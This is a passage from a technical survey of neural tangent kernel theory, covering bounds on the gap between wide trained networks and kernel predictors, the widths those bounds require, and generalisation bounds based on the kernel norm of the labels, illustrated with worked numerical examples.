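The right output scale keeps a network near its linearised model, but to use the error inequality we also need an upper bound, in terms of $n$, $m$ and $d$, on the distance between the trained network and the kernel predictor on new inputs. Any proof of such a bound has to deal with a circular dependence. The weights stay near their starting values if the training error shrinks quickly, the error shrinks quickly if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays well above zero, and that eigenvalue stays well above zero if the weights stay near their starting values.

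### Breaking the circle on the training inputs

Bartlett and colleagues give the argument for any model whose gradients change smoothly with the weights. Let $J(\theta)$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the output at each training example, so that the kernel matrix is $K=JJ^\top$. Let $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest singular values of $J(\theta_0)$, whose squares are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the initial kernel matrix. Let $\Lambda$ be the most that $J$ can change per unit change in the weights, and let $E_t$ be the Euclidean norm of the vector of training errors at time $t$. With labels of size 1 and an initial output of zero, $E_0$ is about $\sqrt n$.

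The proof follows gradient flow until the weights leave the ball of radius $R=\sigma_{\min}/(2\Lambda)$ around their starting point, if they ever do.

1. Inside the ball, $J$ has changed by at most $\Lambda R=\sigma_{\min}/2$. Its smallest singular value is still at least $\sigma_{\min}/2$, so the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least a quarter of its starting value.
2. The squared training error therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\sigma_{\min}^2t/2n}$.
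3. The weights move at speed $\|J^\top(y-u_t)\|/n$, and $E_t$ falls at least $\sigma_{\min}/2$ times as fast as the weights move. Each unit of distance uses up at least $\sigma_{\min}/2$ units of error. Since the error starts at $E_0$, the whole path has length at most $2E_0/\sigma_{\min}$.
4. If $2E_0/\sigma_{\min}<R$, the path is too short to reach the edge of the ball. The weights never leave it, and steps 1 to 3 hold for all time.

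Rearranging the inequality in step 4 gives the condition of the theorem:

$$\Lambda E_0<\tfrac14\,\sigma_{\min}^2 .$$

The criterion $\rho$ of Chizat and colleagues divides the same kind of product by the square of the largest slope, whereas this condition divides by the square of the smallest.

For the one-weight model $f(w)=\alpha(w^2-1)/2$ with a single label of 1, both $\Lambda$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ equal $\alpha$, so the condition is $\alpha>4$. At $\alpha=10$ the theorem limits the weight's movement to 0.2, and the weight actually moves 0.095. At $\alpha=1$ it moves 0.73, outside the ball of radius 0.5, so the proof fails even though gradient flow still fits the label.

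### From the training inputs to new ones

Nothing so far concerns inputs outside the training set. The proof reaches them through the weights. While the weights stay in the ball, the kernel matrix drifts from its starting value by at most $\tfrac52\sigma_{\max}\Lambda$ times the distance travelled. Since the error decays exponentially, the total effect of this drift is finite. Integrating over time limits the difference between the two models' training outputs, and a second integration limits the difference between the network's weights $\theta_t$ and the weights $\bar\theta_t$ of the linearised model trained on the same data:

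$$\|\theta_t-\bar\theta_t\|_2\;\le\;180\,\frac{\Lambda\,\sigma_{\max}^2}{\sigma_{\min}^5}\,E_0^2 .$$

Nearby weights give nearby functions wherever the gradients are bounded, whether or not the input was in the training set. Adding the Taylor error to the effect of the difference in weights gives, for all $t$,

$$\|f(\theta_t)-f_{\rm lin}(\bar\theta_t)\|\;\le\;\Big(\frac{4\Lambda'}{\sigma_{\min}^2}+180\,G\,\frac{\Lambda\,\sigma_{\max}^2}{\sigma_{\min}^5}\Big)E_0^2 .$$

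Here $G$ is the largest root-mean-square change in the function on new inputs per unit change in the weights at initialization, and $\Lambda'$ is the maximum rate at which the function's derivative with respect to the weights can change as the weights move.

The constants in the bound are crude. In the one-weight model at $\alpha=10$, with the training input also used as the new input, the bound is 18.4, while the true gap never exceeds 0.031.

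A wide network can stay close to its linearised model under losses other than the squared loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) gives conditions on the loss under which the gap stays at most of order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ throughout training, for some constant $c$. With another loss, however, training the linearised model is no longer kernel regression, so a regression bound does not apply to it.

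### Widths for a two-layer network

Bartlett and colleagues then work out the theorem for a two-layer network with fixed output weights of $\pm1$, a smooth activation and an output factor $\alpha/\sqrt m$. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions. The number of examples lies between $d$ and a fixed power of $d$, and the activation must be rich enough to keep the kernel matrix invertible over that range. With mirrored initialisation, the quantities in the theorem have the following sizes with high probability, up to constants:

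| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Initial error $E_0$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| Smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ | at least $\alpha\sqrt d$ |
| Largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$ | at most $\alpha\sqrt n$ |
| Rate of change $\Lambda$ | at most $\alpha\sqrt{dn/m}$ |

Substituting them into the condition $\Lambda E_0<\sigma_{\min}^2/4$ gives $m\gg n^2/(\alpha^2d)$. Under that condition gradient flow fits every label exponentially fast. For $\alpha\ge1$, the gap on new inputs satisfies

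$$\|f(\theta_t)-f_{\rm lin}(\bar\theta_t)\|\;\le\;\frac C\alpha\left(\sqrt{\frac{n^2}{md}}+\sqrt{\frac{n^5}{md^4}}\right).$$

The second square root is the larger one whenever $n>d$.

For $n=1{,}000$, $d=100$ and the ordinary scale $\alpha=1$, and ignoring constants, the training guarantee needs more than $n^2/d=10^4$ neurons, while guaranteeing a small gap needs more than $n^5/d^4=10^7$. Between those widths, the theorem guarantees that the network fits its training data but gives no useful bound on how far its predictions on other inputs differ from those of kernel regression. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes $10^9$ neurons, or $10^{11}$ weights.

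The width requirement becomes stricter with more data, because a convergence rate carries over only if the gap shrinks along with the kernel's error. For an excess risk of $n^{-2/3}$, the gap has to shrink like $n^{-1/3}$, so $m$ has to grow like $n^{17/3}$ at fixed $d$. Ten times as much data would require about 460,000 times as many neurons. Bartlett and colleagues do not expect the condition $m\gg n^5/d^4$ to be tight, so these figures probably overstate the width that networks need.

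A large output factor removes most of the width requirement. If the network's output starts at zero and $\alpha\to\infty$, the only remaining condition is $md\gg n\log n$, which is barely more weights than the network needs to fit the labels. In the example, that is about 70 neurons. With 100 neurons, the training guarantee requires $\alpha$ above roughly 10, and $\alpha$ of about 3,000 brings the bound on the gap down to 0.1, again ignoring constants.

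Even so, a network of 100 neurons is close only to its own linearised model. Results on finite-width linearised networks exist for high-dimensional data and can be combined directly with a large $\alpha$, but results on the infinite-width kernel still require a large width.

### The cost of the smallest eigenvalue

For the high-dimensional Gaussian inputs in the table above, $\sigma_{\min}$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, but in low dimension it does. If two training inputs have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at most $\tfrac12\|g_1-g_2\|^2$, so one pair of close inputs can make it small. With a smooth activation, inputs at distance $\delta$ have gradients that differ by order $\delta$, so the eigenvalue is at most of order $\delta^2$. ReLU gradients jump, which allows a larger eigenvalue. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of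 Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, prove that for a two-layer ReLU network on one-dimensional inputs, the smallest eigenvalue is proportional to the smallest distance between any two inputs.

For 1,000 evenly spaced points on the unit interval, the smallest distance between two inputs is about $10^{-3}$. For 1,000 random points it is typically about $10^{-6}$, and with a smooth activation the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, $\sigma_{\min}^2$, is then at most about $10^{-12}$. For inputs of bounded length, the training condition is roughly $m\gg n^2/\sigma_{\min}^4$, which for the random points means at least $10^{30}$ neurons.

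Even on small, well-spread data, the guaranteed widths are very large. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) verified the half of the argument that concerns the training inputs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers two-layer networks with a smooth bounded activation such as tanh, fixed biases, mirrored initialisation and both layers of weights trained. Its only assumption about the data is that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of the infinite-width kernel matrix is positive.

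Because the theorem's constants are explicit, Zhu could compute the widths it requires. In ten random draws of 16 inputs from the unit sphere in 8 dimensions, $\lambda_0$ lay between 0.048 and 0.066. For these inputs, the theorem requires about $2\times10^8$ neurons for the initial kernel to be close enough to its limit, and between $2.5\times10^{15}$ and $5.4\times10^{15}$ for it to stay close throughout training. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it requires at least $10^{16}$.

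Much of this comes from the method of proof. Zhu's condition on the drift grows like $n^4/\lambda_0^4$, whereas the condition of Bartlett and colleagues, for a network whose output weights stay fixed, grows like $n^2/\lambda_0^2$. With $n=16$ and $\lambda_0=0.05$, these are about $10^{10}$ and $10^5$. The step that controls the starting kernel is also loose. The standard inequality for averages of random matrices uses a worst-case variance, and replacing this with the actual covariance cut the estimated width for a fixed accuracy on 32 inputs from 1.7 million neurons to between 14,000 and 18,000. Zhu has not yet built this refinement into the full theorem.

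The formal proof also required a choice of how to measure distance between weight vectors, which authors usually leave unstated. The second derivative of the network is a sum of one term per neuron, scaled by $1/\sqrt m$. If every neuron may move by one unit, the $m$ terms can add up to order $\sqrt m$, and the Taylor bound grows with the width. If the squared movements of all neurons add up to at most one, the sum is of order $1/\sqrt m$, as the proof requires. Bounding the largest movement of any single neuron is therefore not enough for this step.

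### ReLU networks, uniformly over inputs and times

For ReLU networks $\Lambda$ is infinite, because a neuron's gradient jumps when its input $w_r\cdot x$ changes sign. Proofs for ReLU networks count the neurons whose input can change sign during training. If $w_r$ starts as a standard Gaussian vector and $x$ has length 1, the chance that $w_r\cdot x$ starts within 0.01 of zero is about 0.8%. If no neuron's weights move by more than 0.01, at most about 0.8% of the neurons can change sign at $x$, and the kernel changes by a correspondingly small amount. In a wide network, each neuron's weights move only by order $1/\sqrt m$.

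Lai and colleagues prove a uniform result, like the one that Li and colleagues cite, that keeps the gap between the network and kernel regression within any tolerance $\varepsilon$ at all times and at every input in a bounded region. They use mirrored initialisation and train all weights and neuron biases. Earlier results held at one fixed input at a time, which is not enough for the error inequality because the excess risk averages over all inputs. At each initialisation, the network could deviate from kernel regression on a different small set of inputs, and a result for single inputs does not limit the size of that deviation.

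The theorem guarantees this only for a "sufficiently wide" network. Lai and colleagues give no formula for the required width, which depends on the training inputs through $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Their proof bounds the size of the kernel predictor by $\sqrt n\,\|y\|_2/\lambda_{\min}$. For 1,000 evenly spaced points and labels of size 1, this bound is about a million, although the actual predictor is about the size of the labels. To control the excess risk to within $\varepsilon$, the proof therefore requires the gap between the network and the kernel predictor to be about a million times smaller than $\varepsilon$.

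*On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (2023) extends the uniform result to ReLU networks with many layers. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, remove the dependence of the width on the particular sample. They work on an event where the smallest eigenvalue exceeds a prescribed function of $n$ and the failure probability, which makes their width a polynomial in $n$ and $\log n$. Because a few bad initialisations could invalidate the bound they need on the average error, they replace the network by zero whenever the event fails. Their guarantee therefore applies to this modified predictor, which agrees with the trained network except in rare cases.

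Mirrored initialisation makes these proofs easier, but the trained network can stay close to its kernel counterpart without it. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) shows that, without mirroring, a wide network still converges uniformly to a kernel gradient flow. This flow starts from a random draw from a Gaussian process, which adds error.

### Limiting the time instead of the eigenvalue

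Training that stops early needs no lower limit on the eigenvalues, because there is another way to limit how far the weights travel. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $\|d\theta_t/dt\|^2$. The integral of the squared speed therefore cannot exceed the starting loss $L(\theta_0)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|_2\le\sqrt{t\,L(\theta_0)} .$$

If the network's output starts at zero and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$, the parameters move a distance of at most $\sqrt{t/2}$ by time $t$. At $t=100$ this bound is about 7, regardless of the network's width or how close together the inputs are. In a network of large width $m$, a movement of this size changes the gradients only by order $1/\sqrt m$.

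Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a bound for fully connected networks with $L$ hidden layers of width $m$, a smooth bounded activation and inputs on the unit sphere. The hidden layers train by ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$ for $T$ steps, so that $\eta T$ plays the part of time. The output weights stay fixed, and the network starts from zero. With high probability,

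$$\|f_{\rm net}-f_{\rm ker}\|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C^L\,d\,(\eta T)^4}{m}$$

up to logarithms, where $f_{\rm ker}$ comes from the same number of steps of gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel. The constant $C$ depends on the activation. The bound holds if $\eta$ is below a constant that shrinks exponentially with depth and $\eta T$ stays below $n$ divided by a logarithm and another such constant.

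Doubling the training time multiplies the required width by 16. With $d=100$, a squared gap of 0.01 requires $10^8$ neurons when $\eta T=10$ and $10^{12}$ when $\eta T=100$, ignoring constant factors.

For stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, the bound on the average squared gap is weaker. The power of $\eta T$ rises from 4 to 5, and the bound gains a term $\eta\log T$ that does not shrink with width. At $\eta T=10$ with $\eta=0.01$, this term is about 0.07. Reducing it to about 0.001 at the same $\eta T$ takes a step size of about 0.0001 and 100,000 steps. Transferring a small kernel error to a network trained this way therefore requires small steps as well as a large width.

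### Replacing the random kernel by its limit

The bound of Zhou and colleagues covers three changes: from the network to its linearisation at the same weights, from the linearisation to gradient descent with the network's kernel at initialisation, and from that kernel to its infinite-width limit. The last change contributes the factor $d$ and is of the same order in time as the others.

The starting kernel is close to its limit at all pairs of inputs at once, with a largest difference of at most order $C^L\sqrt{d/m}$, up to logarithms. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ is the usual fluctuation of an average over $m$ random neurons. The factor $\sqrt d$ arises because the bound must hold for every pair of inputs. To show this, the proof controls the kernel on a fine grid covering the sphere, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$. For deep ReLU networks, an earlier analysis that Zhou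 and colleagues cite gave only the rate $m^{-1/6}$. Ignoring constants, a kernel accurate to 0.01 requires $10^4$ neurons at the rate $m^{-1/2}$ and $10^{12}$ at the rate $m^{-1/6}$.

Gradient descent with two similar kernels gives similar predictors. If two bounded kernels differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every pair of inputs, the predictors after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ differ by at most order $(\eta T)^2\epsilon$ at every input.

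In continuous time, with labels and kernel values no larger than 1, the reason takes only a few lines. The two lists of training outputs drift apart at a rate of at most $\epsilon$, because their equations differ only through the kernels and the errors have root-mean-square size at most 1. After time $t$ they differ by at most $\epsilon t$. At a new input, the two predictions drift apart at a rate of at most $\epsilon$ from the difference in kernels, plus $\epsilon t$ from the difference in training errors. Integrating gives at most

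$$\epsilon t+\tfrac12\epsilon t^2 .$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ this is 0.06 at $t=10$ and 5.1, which is useless, at $t=100$.

The minimum-norm interpolant is much more sensitive to the kernel, because its formula contains $K^{-1}$. An error of $\epsilon$ in every entry of $K$ can move an eigenvalue by as much as $n\epsilon$, so to be safe $\epsilon$ must be far below $\lambda_{\min}/n$. For evenly spaced points on a line, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is of order $1/n$, this means $\epsilon\ll1/n^2$ and hence $m\gg n^4$. With 1,000 points, this condition requires far more than $10^{12}$ neurons to approximate the starting kernel, without accounting for how the kernel changes in training.

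The original theorem of Jacot and colleagues gives no such numbers. It takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, so it does not describe a network whose layers are all, say, 1,000 neurons wide.

Mirrored initialisation causes a further problem in deep networks. Zhou and colleagues pair up neurons in the last hidden layer only, giving the two neurons in each pair output weights of opposite sign. A weight in an earlier layer affects the output through both neurons in each pair, and the two effects cancel. Its gradient is therefore zero at initialisation, and the initial kernel contains only the last hidden layer's contribution. Their theorem compares the deep network with this reduced kernel, so it cannot be used to transfer regression results for the full tangent kernel to the network. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* avoids the problem by building its network from two complete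 subnetworks, so that the cancellation happens only at the final output.

Zhou and colleagues tested the width dependence by training networks of widths 64, 128, 256 and 512 on inputs from the unit sphere in five dimensions, with labels $0.5x_1+0.3x_2x_3+0.04x_4^2-0.04$. Across five runs at each width, wider networks had a smaller squared gap and test errors closer to that of kernel gradient descent. The squared distance between the weights and their initial values grew roughly linearly with training time, as the theory predicts. However, the gap fell during training after a short initial phase, whereas the upper bound grows with the fourth power of time.

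The bound is therefore pessimistic at least on easy problems. This problem is easy because the target is a quadratic polynomial and the labels have no noise, so the network and the kernel predictor both approach the same function. Noisy labels would be a harder test of the bound, because the two predictors could then fit the noise differently between training points.

### Averaging over initialisations

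The bounds so far hold with high probability over the starting weights. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, instead treat the trained network's output at one new input as a random variable and compare its distribution with the Gaussian one that holds at infinite width. They measure the difference by the quadratic Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square difference that one can achieve by pairing draws from the two distributions. For smooth bounded activations and independent random weights, the squared distance is at most of order

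$$\frac{\log m}{\lambda_0^3\,m\,d}+\frac{d\,(1+t^8)}{\lambda_0^{\,r}\,m^{r/4}},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is again the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix and $r\ge5$ is a constant that one can choose larger for wider networks.

This kind of distance suits the error inequality because, for a fixed training set, the root-mean-square error of the network at that input, averaged over initialisations, is at most that of the Gaussian limit plus the Wasserstein distance. The bound already includes bad initialisations. They produce the factor $t^8$, because on a bad initialisation the proof has no lower limit on the eigenvalues and its estimates grow with time. As long as $t$ grows no faster than a power of $m$, a large enough $r$ makes the term containing $t^8$ negligible. However, the constants depend on the new input, so the theorem does not yet bound the excess risk, which averages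 over all inputs.

Mosig García and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on a single training point at each of several widths from 2 to 256 and found that the distance fell roughly as a power of the width. They suspect their rate is not the best possible, because the squared distance for untrained networks shrinks like $1/m^2$.

A bound of this type can also hide a dependence on the sample size. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, examined a known bound on the distance between an untrained network's outputs at $n$ inputs and their Gaussian limit. For polynomial activations, its constant grows at most like $\sqrt n$, so the bound is of order $\sqrt{n/m}$. They point out that a constant growing with $n$ can cancel the $n^{-1/2}$ decay of a statistical bound. In this case the growth disappears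 if one measures the error per input, as the root-mean-square norm in the error inequality does. Their result is for the untrained network, and once training starts the error depends on the sample size again through the smallest eigenvalue or the stopping time.

### All times or a stopping time

The table sets the main results side by side, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Result | Network | Compared with | Valid for | Uses a smallest eigenvalue | Limit on the gap |
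|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | two-layer, smooth | its own linearised model | all times | yes | $\sqrt{n^5/(md^4)}$ at $\alpha=1$ |
| Lai and colleagues | two-layer, ReLU | infinite-width kernel | all times, all inputs | yes | any $\varepsilon$, width not stated |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep, smooth | infinite-width kernel | $\eta T$ below about $n$ | no | $(\eta T)^2\sqrt{d/m}$ |
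| Mosig García and colleagues | two-layer, smooth | Gaussian limit at one input | $t$ up to a power of $m$ | yes | $\sqrt{1/(\lambda_0^3md)}$ |

The bound of Zhou and colleagues can't be used for the minimum-norm interpolant, because it only covers times short of $t=n$. The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are bounded, so the average of its eigenvalues is bounded, and so is the smallest one, $\kappa$. The error along the corresponding eigenvector shrinks like $e^{-\kappa t/n}$, so removing 99% of it takes a time of about $4.6n/\kappa$. A result about interpolation therefore needs a bound that holds for all times, and such a bound requires a width or an output scale that depends on $\kappa$.

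Bounds that hold at all training times also apply to early stopping, but they require more neurons than necessary. By the stopping time, the predictor has hardly begun to fit the components along the small eigenvalues, yet the proof requires enough neurons to keep those eigenvalues away from zero. For 1,000 random inputs on an interval and a smooth activation, that requirement was at least $10^{30}$ neurons. If training stops at $\eta T=30$, the quantity $d(\eta T)^4$ is about 2.4 million for inputs on a sphere in three dimensions, before dividing by the square of the desired gap.

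Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, also rely on early stopping, for two-layer networks. They assume nothing about the input distribution except that the inputs are bounded, and they give the stopping time and a lower limit on the width. A drawback of early stopping is that the required width depends on the stopping time, which depends on how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. A rougher target needs longer training, and at a fixed $n$ each doubling of the training time multiplies the required width by 16 under the bound of Zhou and colleagues.

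## Carrying over a bound computed from the labels

The error inequality also requires a bound on the kernel predictor's own error. One of the oldest such bounds depends on the predictor's RKHS norm, and it shows that a function with a small norm that fits the training data also does well on new inputs. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extend this principle to ReLU networks without comparing the network with the kernel predictor on new inputs. They use the kernel to calculate how far training moves the weights, then bound the error of every network within that distance of the initial weights.

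Their network has one hidden layer, and its output weights stay fixed at $+1$ or $-1$. The inputs have length 1 and the labels lie between $-1$ and 1. Let $H$ be the infinite-width kernel matrix on the training inputs, whose entry for two inputs at an angle $\varphi$ is $\cos\varphi\,(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$, and let $\lambda_0$ be a positive lower limit on its smallest eigenvalue. If the network is wide enough and gradient descent runs until it fits the labels, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

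$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/(\lambda_0\delta))}{n}}\right).$$

The test error here is the average of a loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and changes no faster than the prediction, such as the absolute error capped at 1. For labels of $\pm1$, the same bound also holds for the fraction of new examples that the network misclassifies. This error includes the noise in the labels of new examples, which the excess risk excludes.

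$y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the squared RKHS norm of the minimum-norm interpolant. Anyone with the training set can compute it before training a network, and it does not depend on the network's width.

For two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, the matrix $H$ has $\tfrac12$ on its diagonal and $\tfrac16$ off it, so its eigenvalues are $\tfrac23$ along $(1,1)$ and $\tfrac13$ along $(1,-1)$. Equal labels $(1,1)$ give $y^\top H^{-1}y=3$, and opposite labels $(1,-1)$ give 6. The inputs are similar under the kernel, so equal labels are easier to fit. At 120 degrees the off-diagonal entry is $-\tfrac1{12}$ and the order reverses, with 4.8 for equal labels and 3.4 for opposite ones. With only two examples the bound exceeds 1 in all four cases, so it is useless as a guarantee, but it still ranks the labellings.

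### From the length of the path to the test error

The proof starts from the linearised model. Let $J$ again be the matrix whose rows are the gradients at the training examples, so that $K=JJ^\top$, and let $\Delta$ be the displacement of the weights. If the starting output is zero, a gradient step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta J^\top(y-J\Delta)$ to $\Delta$. Adding up all the steps gives

$$\Delta_\infty=J^\top K^{-1}y,\qquad \|\Delta_\infty\|_2^2=y^\top K^{-1}JJ^\top K^{-1}y=y^\top K^{-1}y .$$

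The weights therefore move a distance of exactly $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, which is 1.73 for equal labels in the 60-degree example and 2.45 for opposite ones. In a wide network $K$ is close to $H$, and by a coupling argument like those in the previous section, the real weights end up within a distance $B\approx\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ of their start.

The next step measures how flexible the networks inside this ball are. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions $\mathcal F$ is

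$$\mathcal R(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\xi\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i),$$

where each $\xi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It is the average success of the best function in the set at matching pure coin flips. A single fixed function scores 0, and a set of functions with values between $-1$ and 1 that can reproduce any pattern of signs scores 1.

For the linearised model the calculation is short. Among displacements of length at most $B$, the one that best matches the signs points along $J^\top\xi$ and achieves $B\|J^\top\xi\|_2$. The average of $\|J^\top\xi\|_2^2$ over the signs is the sum of the diagonal entries of $K$, which is about $n/2$. Hence

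$$\mathcal R\;\le\;\frac Bn\sqrt{\frac n2}=\frac{B}{\sqrt{2n}} .$$

In the 60-degree example the exact value is $0.493B$ and the formula gives $0.5B$. The formula depends on how far the weights can move but not on their number. For the actual network, neurons whose inputs change sign inside the ball add extra terms, which vanish as the width grows.

With high probability, a standard theorem then bounds the test error of every function in the set by its training error plus $2\mathcal R$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The trained network has almost no training error, and the leading term of the bound is $2B/\sqrt{2n}$. The theorem requires the set to be chosen before seeing the data, but $B$ depends on the labels. Arora and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, all at once, and use the smallest ball that contains the trained weights. This adds the logarithm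 in the second term.

This requires a very wide network. The network starts from ordinary random weights without mirroring, so its initial output is not zero. The theorem makes that output small by shrinking the initial input weights to a scale $\omega$ of order $\lambda_0\delta/n$. This does not change the kernel, because whether a ReLU neuron is active depends only on the direction of its weights. But a neuron with smaller weights switches between active and inactive after a smaller movement, so the network needs more neurons to compensate. The theorem states only that the width must be polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$. Collecting the error terms in the proof, with $\omega$ as large as the theorem allows, gives a width of order $n^{10}/\lambda_0^8$ at a fixed $\delta$.

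### True labels and random labels

Arora and colleagues compared $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$ with test error on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR. Each task had 10,000 training images with labels of $\pm1$. They replaced a varying share of the training and test labels with random $\pm1$ labels, then trained networks of 10,000 neurons to convergence. As the share of random labels rose, the quantity also rose and closely followed the trend of the test error.

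This happens because true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. The quantity $y^\top H^{-1}y$ sums the squared components of the labels, each divided by its eigenvalue, so it is much larger for random labels. Random labels also take longer to learn, because kernel gradient descent fits components with small eigenvalues last. When Arora and colleagues placed the labels entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, training was extremely slow.

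With 10,000 examples, the proof requires a width above $10^{40}$, so the theorem does not cover these networks. The experiment is evidence that the kernel norm ranks labellings correctly at ordinary widths, but it does not guarantee a bound on any network's error.

### Functions with a bounded norm

Suppose the labels have no noise and the target $f^*$ lies in the RKHS. The target fits every label, so the minimum-norm interpolant, whose squared norm is $y^\top H^{-1}y$, cannot have a larger norm. Hence $y^\top H^{-1}y\le\|f^*\|^2_{\rm RKHS}$ for every $n$, and the leading term falls like $1/\sqrt n$. If $\|f^*\|^2_{\rm RKHS}\le M$, the leading term is below 0.1 once $n$ exceeds $200M$.

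Which functions have a small norm depends on the power series of the kernel. With $u=x\cdot x'$,

$$k(x,x')=\frac u4+\frac{u^2}{2\pi}+\frac{u^4}{12\pi}+\dots$$

The series contains $u$ and all the even powers. Each term is a kernel of its own, so a target that one term can represent is at most as expensive under the whole sum as under that term alone. Arora and colleagues deduce that labels of the form $(\beta\cdot x)^p$, with $p$ equal to 1 or even, satisfy

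$$\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}\le3p\,\|\beta\|_2^{\,p},$$

and that the right-hand sides add up for sums of such functions. This covers linear and quadratic functions and small networks with polynomial activations. For a linear function with $\|\beta\|_2=1$, their proof gives $M=4$, or 800 examples for a leading term of 0.1.

The number of examples needed rises steeply for functions that vary quickly. For $\cos(\beta\cdot x)-1$, the bound on the norm is $3\|\beta\|_2\sinh\|\beta\|_2$. Reducing the leading term of the generalisation bound to 0.1 then takes about 2,500 examples when $\|\beta\|_2=1$ and about 250 million when $\|\beta\|_2=5$.

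Cubic functions are missing, because the series has no odd power above the first. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the gravitational force law and other analytic functions*, restore the odd powers by appending a constant to every input, which acts as a bias for each neuron. They then extend the result to functions with a convergent power series. For a function $g(\beta\cdot x)$, replace every coefficient of the series of $g$ by its absolute value and call the result $\tilde g$. Up to constants, the norm is at most

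$$\|\beta\|\,\tilde g'(\|\beta\|)+\tilde g(0).$$

Taking absolute values ignores cancellations, so $e^{-u^2}$, which never exceeds 1, gets the same bound as $e^{u^2}$, which grows rapidly. Similar formulas hold for products and compositions, with the same structure as the product and chain rules. The method also applies to other kernels, and the comparison favours ReLU networks. For a tenth power, the factor is $p=10$ for ReLU networks and $\sqrt{10!}\approx1{,}900$ for the Gaussian kernel.

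Their main example is Newton's law of gravitation for $k$ bodies. The force grows without bound as two bodies approach each other, so they assume that the ratio $R$ of the largest to the smallest distance is bounded, approximate the law by a polynomial, and apply the product and chain rules to it. They conclude that $k^{O(\ln(k/\epsilon))}$ examples suffice for an error of $\epsilon$, where the constant in the exponent contains $R^2$. For five bodies, $R=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, their explicit formula gives more than $10^{2000}$ examples.

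In practice, far fewer examples were enough. Agarwala and colleagues generated 5 million examples with a minimum distance corresponding to $R=10$, held out a tenth for testing, and trained networks with 1,000 neurons. ReLU networks learned the force with a small error for hundreds of bodies. A network corresponding to the Gaussian kernel did worse as the number of bodies $k$ grew, and its error exceeded half the range of the forces at around 400 bodies. The bounds correctly predicted that the ReLU networks would do better, but they were too large to be useful as estimates of how many examples were needed.

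Adding the constant input made little difference, and Agarwala and colleagues suspect that the difficulty with odd powers comes from the proof technique. The experiment is weak evidence for that. With five bodies, the network had about 25,000 weights for 4.5 million training examples, far too few to fit every label while the weights barely moved. It may have learned the odd powers by changing its features.

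### Deep networks

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar bound for ReLU networks with $L$ layers, all of them trained. They consider classification with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, and one pass of stochastic gradient descent. The proof is different because each example is used only once. The current weights do not depend on a new example, so the loss on it is an unbiased sample of the test loss. The average of these losses therefore estimates the average test error along the run. The loss is almost convex in the weights near their initial values, so this average cannot be much worse than the loss of the best fixed weights in a small ball around those values.

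The result limits the expected classification error of a randomly chosen iterate. It is at most four times the training loss of the best linearised model in a ball of size $R$, plus a term of order $LR/\sqrt n$. (This $R$ measures how far the weights may move, in units of $1/\sqrt m$.) The required width grows like $n^7$, which is $10^{21}$ for 1,000 examples. Working out how large $R$ must be to fit the labels turns this into

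$$\text{classification error}\;\lesssim\;L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y}{n}}$$

up to logarithms, where $\Theta$ is the infinite-width kernel matrix of the deep network. In this form the theorem does not specify the width. Since classification only needs the right sign, one may also replace $y$ by any labels with the same signs and sizes of at least 1, and use whichever are cheapest.

Each additional trained layer adds a kernel to the sum and lowers the norm. In the 60-degree example with a two-layer network, also training the output weights reduces $y^\top\Theta^{-1}y$ from 3 to 0.88 for equal labels and from 6 to 2.76 for opposite labels.

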